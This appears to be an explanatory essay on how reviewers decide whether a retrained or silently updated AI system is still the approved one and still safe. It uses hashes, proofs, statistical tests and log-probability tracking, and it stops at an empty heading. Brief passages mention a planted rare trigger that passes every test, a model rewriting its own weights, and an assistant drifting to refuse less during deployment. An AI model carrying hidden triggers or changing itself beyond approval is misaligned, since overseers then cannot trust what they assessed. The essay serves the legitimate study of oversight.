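# Proof and statistical confidence in judging whether a changing AI system is still the same and still safe

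## Updates, guarantees and the two questions to be answered

Before a hospital, bank or public authority lets an AI system do consequential work, assessors test it, read its documentation and decide whether to approve it. Their decision applies to the version they assessed, but most AI systems keep changing afterwards. Makers retrain them on newer data, suppliers replace the software around them, and some systems keep learning from the people who use them. An *adaptive system* is an AI system whose behaviour changes after approval, whether through updates by its maker, learning in use or changes it makes to itself. An *update* is any change to weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training), code, prompts, tools or serving software that can alter the system's behaviour. The *baseline* is the version that the assessors approved, and the *predecessor* is the version in use immediately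 before a given update. At the first update, the baseline and the predecessor are the same version, but by the fiftieth they may have little in common.

Somebody then has to decide whether the approval still holds. They can look for a mathematical proof, or for statistical evidence from a sample of the system's behaviour. Either way, they need a definite claim to support, and "the approval still holds" can mean that the system is still the same or that it is still safe.

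### A triage classifier that changes every week

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an AI system in the emergency department of a hospital in the European Union. The system marks each arriving patient as high or low priority, and staff use its output in triage, when they decide whom to treat first. The provider tested the system extensively before sale and obtained official certification. Twelve healthcare institutions hold licences for it. Then an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also introduces constraints to reduce disparities between age groups and adds counterfactual explanations, which tell staff what would have had to be different about a patient for the priority to change. Meanwhile, the hospital's own data engineers modify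 the system without the provider's oversight. The system's accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is "the same". Many clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full, costly reassessment.

In a simplified version of the case, the provider retrains the classifier every week, with no end date, and the certificate rests on one safety requirement, a miss rate of no more than 2%. The miss rate is the percentage of patients needing urgent treatment whom the classifier marks as low priority. (The 2% is an illustration; Ferrario gives no such figure.) Every Monday the hospital receives a new version and faces an identity question, whether this is still the approved system, and a safety question, whether it still meets its safety requirement.

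*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction for "copies", systems made by replacing the training data or learning algorithm of an original. The first question is whether the copy behaves in the same way as the original, or similarly enough. The second, if the original was trustworthy, is how much of that trustworthiness the copy preserves.

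### Each answer can be yes while the other is no

Suppose first that the provider stops retraining. The classifier misses 0.5% of urgent patients under 70 and 4% of those over 70. In an ordinary month, one urgent patient in ten is over 70, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%, well within the requirement. During the outbreak, half of the urgent patients are over 70, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.25%. The classifier no longer meets its requirement, even though its software is unchanged and it is still the approved system under any rule that compares software.

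Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to predict at triage whether a patient will need admission. They used 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, and then ran the model unchanged on the visits of the next six years. Its average error in forecasting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that rise is probably because the starting error was measured on the same data that the team used to build the model, which makes it look smaller. The model's ability to rank patients by their likelihood of admission rose slightly on average, from 0.860 to 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the unchanged model still met its requirement therefore depends on which of the two measures the requirement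 names. Two regularly retrained versions forecast beds better, with mean errors of 4.02 and 4.48, though their errors also grew over the six years.

Hospitals have also had this problem with systems in use. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported too many of them. The model is widely used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A changed mix of patients may have degraded the model, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, but even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward.

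Now the reverse. The provider retrains the triage classifier on outbreak patients, adds the age constraints and the new explanations, and brings the miss rate down to 1%. The safety requirement holds. Yet Ferrario concludes that additions of this kind alter the commitments against which the system counts as working properly, and that unless the provider planned for them in advance, the original system has ceased to exist. One can dispute that, since the answer depends on an identity criterion, a stated rule for when two versions count as the same system for a given purpose. (The rule in Ferrario (2025), *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats a lost level of trustworthiness as itself a break in identity. Under it the frozen classifier above would stop being the same system, but a safe version could still be a new one.)

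Whether an updated AI system is still the same system matters even if the new version is safe, because liability, insurance, regulatory duties and users' experience all attach to a particular approved system. Clinicians learn over months when to trust a classifier and where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date overnight. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where the same input produces a different output after an update and even expert users cannot explain why. They point out that this can happen even when the original approval fully permits the update.

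### How a system changes

In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) count 48 techniques for altering an existing model. A reviewer can do much of the work knowing only a few of them.

Retraining updates the model on newer or additional data and can alter every weight. The triage provider retrains weekly. Fine-tuning also continues the training, usually on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. Afdideh and colleagues warn that people use the term for changing all the weights, changing only some layers, and training a small added module while the rest stays fixed. A reviewer who reads "fine-tuned" in a change log therefore can't tell how much of the model changed.

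In both cases training and use remain separate, so assessors can test each new version before anybody relies on it. In continual learning, or learning in use, the weights change while the system serves people, so the system begins to differ from the version that assessors tested as soon as it goes into service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses some requests. Users push back, many of them with legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it or issued an update.

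Other changes leave the weights alone. A maker can rewrite the standing instructions that a language model receives with every request, or change the collection of documents that it consults. These changes are easier to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a harmful document can be deleted, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. But being easier to reverse does not make a change's effects smaller. Suppose the triage model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the surrounding software marks everyone above 0.30 as high priority. If an engineer raises that threshold to 0.40, the model stays the same, but some urgent patients who used to go to the front of the queue will now wait. Ferrario and Hatherley note that replacing data pipelines, software libraries or user interfaces can also alter outputs or how people interpret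 them.

Finally, some systems modify themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that edited some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

### What a proof is

A *specification* is a precise statement of the behaviour that a system must show or avoid. For example, "Raising a patient's severity score, with everything else unchanged, never turns a high priority into a low one" is a specification, while "Treat the sickest first" is too vague to be one.

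A *proof* is an argument whose conclusion follows from stated assumptions about a model of the system, where "model" means a mathematical description and not the trained model itself. Suppose the triage classifier is of the simplest kind. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds the results,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and marks the patient high priority when s is at least some threshold t. Let x₁ be the severity score. If x₁ rises by an amount d while everything else stays fixed, s changes by w₁d. If w₁ is zero or positive, s cannot fall, so a patient who was at or above t remains there. That is a complete proof of the specification. It covers every possible patient, including patients unlike any that the hospital has ever seen, and after each weekly retraining a reviewer only has to look at whether w₁ is still at least zero.

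The proof also doesn't cover the 2% requirement. A classifier that marked everybody low priority would satisfy the specification but miss every emergency.

Testing checks particular cases, while formal verification (proof, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets its specification) covers every case within a given model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this contrast and adds that the guarantee is only as good as the model. In the triage case, the proof assumes that the hospital's software computes the sum above and that a higher recorded score means a sicker patient, so it cannot catch a nurse's typing error.

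It is good practice to write such assumptions down. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), have a computer-checked proof about its actual code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted: that about 340 lines of low-level code (in the ARM version) are correct, that the hardware works as described, and that the kernel has started up properly. The last assumption leaves about 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the proof. A further proof, that secrets do not leak, covers only the channels in the model, which do not include the timing of operations. The developers regard the list as a strength, because someone who wants to trust the system can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines.

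### What a confidence level is

The hospital needs data to check the 2% requirement. A *statistical guarantee* is a claim reached by a procedure that errs with at most a stated probability, given assumptions about how the data were sampled. In one such procedure, the hospital randomly picks 228 patients who turned out to need urgent treatment and whose records were not used in training. It runs the new version on those records and approves it only if it misses none of these patients.

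If the true miss rate is exactly 2%, each patient has a 98% chance of a correct marking, and the chance of 228 correct markings in a row is 0.98²²⁸, or just under 1%. If the true rate is higher, the chance is smaller. The procedure therefore has at most a 1% chance of approving an unsafe version. Its *confidence level* is 99%, the rate at which it avoids that error over many uses.

The chance that an approved version is safe depends partly on how common unsafe versions were before testing, so a 99% confidence level does not mean that this chance is 99%. Suppose a poor retraining process produces 1,000 candidate versions, of which 900 are unsafe, with a miss rate just above 2%, and 100 are safe, with a miss rate of 1%. About 9 of the unsafe versions pass by luck. The test is strict, so only about 10 of the safe ones pass, and nearly half of the approved versions are unsafe. If a good process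 instead produces 900 safe versions and 100 unsafe ones, about 91 safe versions and 1 unsafe version pass, so roughly 1% of the approved versions are unsafe. The test and its confidence level are the same in both cases, and the test result does not show how common unsafe versions were beforehand.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about confidence intervals, the ranges researchers report around an estimate. On average, 95% of the 95% intervals from valid studies will contain the true value, but any single interval either contains it or does not. Giving a probability that a particular interval contains the true value requires a further assumption, a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible the various values were before the data came in.

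The mistake is common among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this sort in every group, from students to statisticians. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Critics later faulted the questionnaire's methodology, so the exact figure is uncertain, but studies with other questions and participants found similar misunderstandings.

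### Where the sample comes from

The 1% error rate depends on *independent sampling*, which means that each patient in the sample must be a random draw from the population in question and no draw may affect another. Suppose the 228 records belong to 57 patients who each came in four times, and the classifier always treats the same patient the same way. The hospital then has only 57 separate pieces of evidence. A version with a 2% miss rate would pass with probability 0.98⁵⁷, about 32%, but the hospital would still report 228 correct markings and a confidence level of 99%. Greenland and colleagues describe assumptions about random sampling as "deceptively simple to write down mathematically" but hard to satisfy or check in practice.

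The sample must also come from the same population as the cases the system now handles. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the cases behind the evidence. The frozen classifier failed because its evidence came from months with few older patients. This was covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. For example, if a new virus makes a mild cough with normal vital signs dangerous, a patient record that was correctly rated low priority before should now be rated high priority.

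The two can be hard to tell apart from performance figures alone. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested an admission model from before the pandemic on patients who came to a Southampton emergency department during it. The model's score fell from 0.856 to 0.826 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above, mostly because of false alarms. They could not tell from these figures whether more patients now belonged to groups the model had always handled badly or whether the learned relation had stopped holding.

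The severity proof still holds if the mix of patients changes, because it covers all inputs. A proof can also have a probability as its conclusion. Suppose the hospital's software sends each low-priority patient for a second look by a nurse with probability one in ten, independently of the others. Then the chance that 44 patients wrongly marked low-priority all miss a second look is 0.9⁴⁴, which is below 1%. This result requires an assumption about the software's random choices, but no sample of patients. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats formal verification, with its 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", as a special case within a wider family of quantitative assurances.

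The 228-patient test combines the two kinds of reasoning. Anybody can check the algebra showing that an unsafe version passes at most 1% of the time. That algebra assumes the 228 records were independent draws from the patients now arriving at the hospital, and whether they were depends on facts about the hospital.

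## Deciding what must stay the same

The 228-patient test addresses the safety question. To answer the identity question, the hospital must first choose a criterion for identity, which determines what someone must later prove or measure. It could require identical files, identical behaviour, behaviour within a tolerance, the same training process, or the same function with the same commitments. Even an ordinary update can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

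### Identical files

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file will, in practice, change the hash. If the baseline and the new version have different hashes, that proves the files differ. If the hashes match, the files are identical unless someone has made two different files with the same hash, which cryptographers believe is infeasible under a current standard such as SHA-256. A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can keep a copy of the baseline and compare the two files byte by byte.

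A model with identical weights can behave differently if the software or settings around it change. Raising the triage threshold from 0.30 to 0.40, as the engineer did, would not have changed the hash of the model file. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two widely used programs, Transformers and vLLM, run the same language models. The two should perform the same calculation, but the team's tool caught 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 more problems that developers confirmed. Such bugs often produce wrong outputs without causing a crash. A useful hash has to cover weights, settings, code and libraries together. Even then, it shows only that the files are the same, and the frozen classifier that failed its requirement during the outbreak would have passed every hash comparison.

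### Different weights, identical behaviour

Files can also differ while behaviour stays exactly the same. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU operation):

h₁ = max(0, 1x₁ + 2x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − 1x₂)
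y = 2h₁ − 1h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 5, and the output y is 8 − 5 = 3. Now swap the two hidden units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − 1x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 1x₁ + 2x₂)
y = −1h₁ + 2h₂

The same input gives h₁ = 5, h₂ = 4 and y = −5 + 8 = 3. The first file stores the weights as 1, 2, 3, −1, 2, −1 and the second as 3, −1, 1, 2, −1, 2. Every position holds a different number, so the hashes differ. Yet the two networks add the same two terms in a different order, which proves, without any test data, that they give the same output for every possible input.

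A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the orderings of separate layers multiply. *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning* (Glukhov, 2024) counts at least 120! × 80! × 10! equivalent versions of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. That is more than the number of atoms in the universe. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Any positive factor works as well as two, so the number of equivalent versions is infinite. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes this kind of change and many others.

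The same thing works in real language models. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for equivalent versions of a model with 135 million weights that would compress into a smaller file. The search saved 14,416 bytes, a tiny fraction of the file, and the outputs on the sampled inputs were identical to the last digit. Comparing the outputs was necessary because the algebra proves only that two networks agree in exact arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so adding three or more numbers in a different order can change the final digits, and the two networks may not agree on the hospital's machine.

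One can undo a permutation by sorting the units. If the rule is that the unit with the smaller first weight comes first, both versions of the two-unit network become the same file. Glukhov recommends sorting before comparing a retrained network with its predecessor, and measures the remaining difference between weight tables W and W′ as

Φ = Σ(W − W′)² / Σ(W + W′)².

For the incoming weights above, Φ is 26/34, or about 0.76, before sorting and 0 afterwards. Sorting can fail if the weights have also changed slightly, because a small change may alter their order. Units can also behave identically without matching. As Zhao and colleagues point out, max(0, 0x + 0) and max(0, 0x − 1) both output zero for every x, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

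### Glukhov's argument that identity is a convention

Engineers name, version, test and roll back models as though each had its own identity, and regulators ask for the "identification and traceability" of AI systems. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that this identity is a convention that people rarely state, and rejects both behaviour and internal structure as ways to identify a model.

Behaviour fails, on this argument, because any test set is finite. Two networks can agree on all of it and differ elsewhere. Glukhov appeals here to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. A small example makes the same point. Suppose the hospital's tests use only whole-number severity scores, and somebody adds three hidden units that contribute

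b(x) = max(0, x − 6) − 2 max(0, x − 6.5) + max(0, x − 7)

to the output. This is zero at every whole number and 0.5 at x = 6.5. No test on whole-number scores can reveal it, however many the hospital runs. Testing can thus show that two models differ but cannot show that they are the same. With conventional software, a specification states the intended behaviour in advance, so testers can at least in principle check all of it. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and nobody has written down what it should do in each case.

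Structure is no better as a criterion. An architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and units, can be named and compared like any other design. But identifying a model by its weights singles out just one of an enormous number of sets of weights that produce the same function. Besides permutations, Glukhov cites rotations of a model's internal vectors, which leave the products between them unchanged, and normalisation steps that discard scale.

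Glukhov concludes that people can still compare models but should state the rule they are using. If the rule concerns behaviour, they need to say over which inputs and how closely the models must agree. If it concerns structure, they need a way to pick the representative, such as sorting. If it concerns training, they need to say when two training runs count as producing the same system.

The position paper considers three alternative views. On one, matching behaviour within acceptable limits is all that anybody needs. Glukhov replies that no general procedure can establish such a match, and that somebody could alter a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input. This is right about testing. It is too strong as a claim about all procedures, since the permutation argument itself establishes agreement on every input. That is a special case, but for ReLU networks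 there is a general procedure too. A *tolerance* is the largest difference between two versions that a reviewer treats as no difference. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call networks f₁ and f₂ ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X,

and top-1 equivalent if both always rank the same answer highest. Their tool follows a whole region of inputs through both networks at once and bounds the difference at each layer. Proving either property is coNP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as networks grow. That makes it expensive, and for a large model often hopeless, but not impossible in principle.

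A proof of this kind requires access to the weights of both versions. The provider has both and can at least attempt a proof. A hospital that can only send patients' records to the provider's server and read the answers is in the position Glukhov describes. It could still use random sampling to estimate how often the two versions disagree on patients like those sampled, but this would not rule out a rare trigger that somebody planted.

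A second view locates identity in the internal structure. Glukhov objects that, as the permutations show, different weights can give the same function. But an assessor usually wants to know that the same weights in the same software give the same function, and the permutations don't contradict that. Identical files are therefore enough for identical behaviour, apart from rounding differences between hardware, but a hospital that insisted on them would reject harmless changes.

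Others hold that controlling the training process is enough. Glukhov replies, correctly it seems, that this only moves the problem of identity to the process, since somebody must still say which runs count as the same. The triage provider could run an unchanged training program every week for a year, on new records each time, and end with a classifier that treats older patients quite differently. Reviewers can compare hashes to prove that the program has not changed, but this doesn't prove anything about how the classifier behaves.

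Identity is a convention in that people choose the criterion for sameness, depending on what they need it for. But once the hospital has fixed a criterion, whether the new version satisfies it is a question of fact, and the provider cannot settle that question by insisting that the system is "the same".

### The same function and the same commitments

Hospitals care whether their classifier still does its job on the agreed terms, and seldom care which weights it has. Ferrario bases an identity criterion on this idea, following the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artefacts by their purpose and by what counts as working properly. The account has three parts. The *techno-function* is what the designers made the system to do, for example "predict a patient's priority from the triage record". The *trustworthiness profile* is the set of commitments the system must meet, such as accuracy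 above 90% or a cap on false alarms in every demographic group. The *trustworthiness level*, τ(t), is a number that summarises how well the system meets them at time t. In Ferrario's toy example, the only commitment is accuracy above 90%, and τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that.

There are two criteria:

- Over time, a system at t₁ is the same as at t₂ if and only if it has the same techno-function and the same profile at both times, and τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).
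- At one time, systems x and y are the same if and only if they share a techno-function and a profile, and τₓ(t) = τᵧ(t).

The criterion for comparing systems at one time matters to the twelve institutions that license the triage system. If one of them discovers a dangerous fault, the others need to know whether their own copies, which local engineers may have altered, have it too. The criterion also matters for pricing. Ferrario imagines an airport authority buying two face-recognition systems from one vendor, who charges more for the faster one. If speed is not among the commitments and the levels are equal, the authority can treat the two as the same system and refuse to pay extra.

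Requiring equal levels looks too strict, because an improvement changes the level just as a decline does. Suppose a repair raises a classifier's accuracy from 85% to 92%. In the toy example, τ goes from 0.5 to 1, so under this requirement the old system no longer exists. Ferrario therefore defines the level in broad steps, so that small changes don't affect it, and considers reassessment only when a system crosses from one step to another. This helps a good deal, since a rise from 92% to 97% now leaves the level unchanged. But a rise from 89.9% to 90.1% still ends the system's existence, and it is hard to defend a view of identity in which this smaller improvement matters and the larger one doesn't.

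The criterion also fits poorly with one of its examples. Ferrario describes a fitness app whose level falls because of a bug and returns to its original value after an overhaul, and concludes that the app did not persist. But the criterion compares only two dates, and the function, profile and level are the same before the bug and after the overhaul. Read literally, the criterion therefore implies that it is the same app. Ferrario does mention a continuous path between the dates, but the definition puts no condition on what happens along it.

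Replacing "equal to" with "at least as high as" would let improvements pass, but the relation would no longer be identity. Identity has to hold in both directions: if the new version is the same system as the old, the old is the same system as the new. "At least as good as" need not hold in both directions, and it belongs to the safety question. An approval process should probably keep function and profile in the identity criterion and check performance separately. A separate check would also prevent gains elsewhere from offsetting a decline in performance. Ferrario prefers a combined level in which strength in one respect can make up for a temporary weakness in another, but better explanations should not make up for more missed emergencies.

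### Why "close enough" does not chain

Equal levels do have one advantage over tolerances: if version A has the same level as B, and B has the same level as C, then A has the same level as C. Ferrario gives this as a reason for avoiding criteria based on distance.

Suppose the baseline is 95% accurate, and each update may lose up to one percentage point against its predecessor. The versions could score 95, 94, 93 and so on, down to 85 after ten updates. Every update passed, and the system has lost ten points. In general, if aₙ is the accuracy after n updates and ε is the tolerance,

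|a₀ − aₙ| ≤ |a₀ − a₁| + |a₁ − a₂| + … + |aₙ₋₁ − aₙ| ≤ nε.

Proofs accumulate slack in the same way. If the provider proves each week that no patient's score has moved by more than 0.01, then after a year the 52 proofs together show only that no score has moved by more than 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem comes from the idea of "close enough", so a better measure would not remove it. Suppose a rule treats any two versions within ε of each other as the same, and also treats A and C as the same whenever A is the same as B and B is the same as C. That rule must treat every version on the scale as the same, because a series of small steps can connect any two values. Broad bands like Ferrario's avoid this only by having sharp cutoffs, such as the one at 90%.

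In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem, which they called "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Their rule accepted an update if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill people whom a test catches) or specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears) and worsened neither by more than five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measures switching roles each time. Each update met the rule when compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and by the end the approved model was significantly worse than the original on both.

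Measuring against the baseline prevents this, since no approved version can then be more than ε worse than the one that assessors examined. But a model that has improved well beyond the baseline can lose all its gains and still pass. When Feng and colleagues simulated models that improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered, comparison with the baseline did little better than approving everything. The policies that did better required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they approved nearly as many beneficial updates. Comparing each version with its predecessor is also useful because staff would notice a two-point drop even if both versions were within tolerance of the baseline. With a tolerance of one point either way and a baseline of 95%, for example, two successive versions might score 96% and 94%.

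Anyone setting a tolerance also needs to state whether it applies to each case or to an average. In one of Koike-Akino's approximate compressions, a standard measure of text prediction worsened by only 0.03% on held-out text, but the model's first choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) changed in 2.7% of cases. Similarly, two triage classifiers can each miss 20 of the same 1,000 urgent patients, with no overlap between the patients they miss.

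### One update under every criterion

Suppose an update arrives in the sixth week of the outbreak. The provider has run its usual training program on the latest records and changed no commitments. On the same mix of patients, the baseline misses 1.0% of urgent cases, the predecessor 1.6% and the new version 1.8%. The hospital has set a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points for the miss rate and 0.05 for individual scores. One patient's score has risen from 0.28 to 0.41, past the threshold of 0.30, so that patient has moved from low to high priority. For Ferrario's criterion, let the level be 1 if the miss rate is at most 2% and 0 otherwise.

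| Identity criterion | Verdict | Support for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files | Different | Proof: the hashes differ |
| Identical behaviour | Different | Proof: one patient gets a different priority |
| Every score within 0.05 of the predecessor's | Different | Proof: one score moved by 0.13 |
| Miss rate within 0.5 points of the predecessor's | Same | Evidence from a sample of patients |
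| Miss rate within 0.5 points of the baseline's | Different | Evidence from a sample of patients |
| Same training process, with new data allowed | Same | Matching hashes of the training program, and records of the run |
| Same function, profile and level (Ferrario) | Same | Documents for function and profile, evidence for the level |

Unplanned age constraints would have changed the profile, and the last verdict with it.

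Proving a difference is much easier than proving sameness. Reviewers can refute a claim about all inputs with one patient, but to prove it they need the weights of both versions and an argument that covers every case. They can't prove a claim about the miss rate from the weights alone, because the rate also depends on which patients come to the hospital. Under Ferrario's criterion, the claim that the system is the same has two parts. Reviewers can compare the stated function and commitments by reading two documents, but they need evidence that the system still keeps a commitment such as the 2% limit. Some commitments can be proved, including the earlier one that a higher severity score never lowers a patient's priority.

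For the triage classifier, a workable rule would count a version as the approved system if it has the same function and commitments as the baseline and its miss rate is within the tolerance of the baseline's. The hospital would also record a hash of every version so that it can identify which one was running when something went wrong. Under this rule, the sixth week's update no longer counts as the approved system, although it still meets the 2% requirement.

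## Testing whether the system has changed

A hospital that runs the triage classifier on its own machines can compare the hash of today's files with the one it recorded at approval. If the two match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, and the hospital doesn't have to run the classifier to check. But a hash of the weights alone would not detect a change to the threshold, the prompt, the tools or the serving software. A hospital that uses a model over the internet has no files to hash, only the model's name, such as "gpt-4o", and the answers it returns.

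### What a model's name fixes

A hosted language model's answers depend on its weights, standing instructions, document search, misuse filters, and the rules that route each request to a machine. The hosting company can change any of these without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine such companies publish. All nine offer names with a date or version, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering them is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. OpenAI lets customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but it published safety results under the family name "gpt-5-thinking" and did not state which dated version it had tested.

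Even a dated model name can cover many configurations. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is a code for the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. The steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the least steady returned 223. Many of the differences may come from server changes that don't affect behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't document exactly what alters the code, so an auditor can't tell from the code alone.

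Providers could make it easier to check whether a system has changed. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can later check that the system is bit-for-bit identical. A LessWrong post, *safety cases we can check together*, proposes putting such a hash in every deployed model's name and making the computation repeatable so that outsiders can rerun the tests. A provider can also use *attestation*, in which secure hardware signs each answer with a key tied to the exact software and weights it has loaded. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the signature identifies the configuration only if the provider set up the hardware honestly. A hospital whose provider offers none of this has to infer changes from the system's answers.

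### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed, so one different answer doesn't show that the system has changed. Models usually pick their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, rounding depends on which other requests the machine is handling, and this can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The tester therefore needs to know whether today's answers differ from last month's by more than chance would explain.

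Statisticians use a *two-sample test* to check whether a system has changed. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the tester tries to refute. In *model equality testing*, a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin, the null hypothesis is that two systems have the same distribution of answers to every prompt. The tester chooses a *test statistic*, a number that tends to be larger when the two sets of answers differ more. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

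A *permutation test* finds the p-value by shuffling. Suppose a tester measures some score four times last month and four times today:

- last month: −1.02, −0.98, −1.01, −0.99 (average −1.00)
- today: −1.12, −1.08, −1.11, −1.09 (average −1.10)

The statistic is the gap between the averages, 0.10. If nothing has changed, the labels "last month" and "today" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight numbers into two groups of four were equally likely. Only two of them, the real division and the same division with the labels swapped, give a gap as large as 0.10, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A tester who had decided to act on any p-value below 0.05 would conclude that the system has changed.

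The shuffling assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the eight measurements are interchangeable if the system hasn't changed. If today's four all came from one overloaded server, the server affected them all in the same way, and the p-value is too small.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities along with the answer. These *log-probabilities* carry much more information than the chosen token, because they can shift slightly while the token stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very cheap test based on them.

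The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log-probabilities. After doing this several times in each of two periods (ten in the experiments), the tester lists every token that appeared in any reply. If a reply leaves out one of these tokens, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher. Then the tester averages each token's log-probability within each period. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and there are k tokens, the statistic is

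S = (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + |ā₂ − b̄₂| + … + |āₖ − b̄ₖ|) / k.

A permutation test on the pooled replies gives the p-value.

To measure how well this works, the team took five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some on as little as one example, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. For each altered version, they compared the statistic with the values they got from comparing the original with itself. They scored each method by how often a changed pair gave a higher statistic than an unchanged pair, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

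Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing, which compares whole passages of text. Its lead over the quiz may be partly luck, since their uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, but it is far cheaper than either alternative. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the quiz. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small added module. In the one model where the team measured the effect, LoRA moved the weights roughly 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of examples.

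The team also checked 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They used this rule instead of p-values because an hourly test with a 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. No provider confirmed a change. Two that the team contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

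The method has two limits. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, returned log-probabilities. And the statistic can't be used to tell whether a positive result came from new weights, a new prompt or just a new graphics card.

### Testing with text alone

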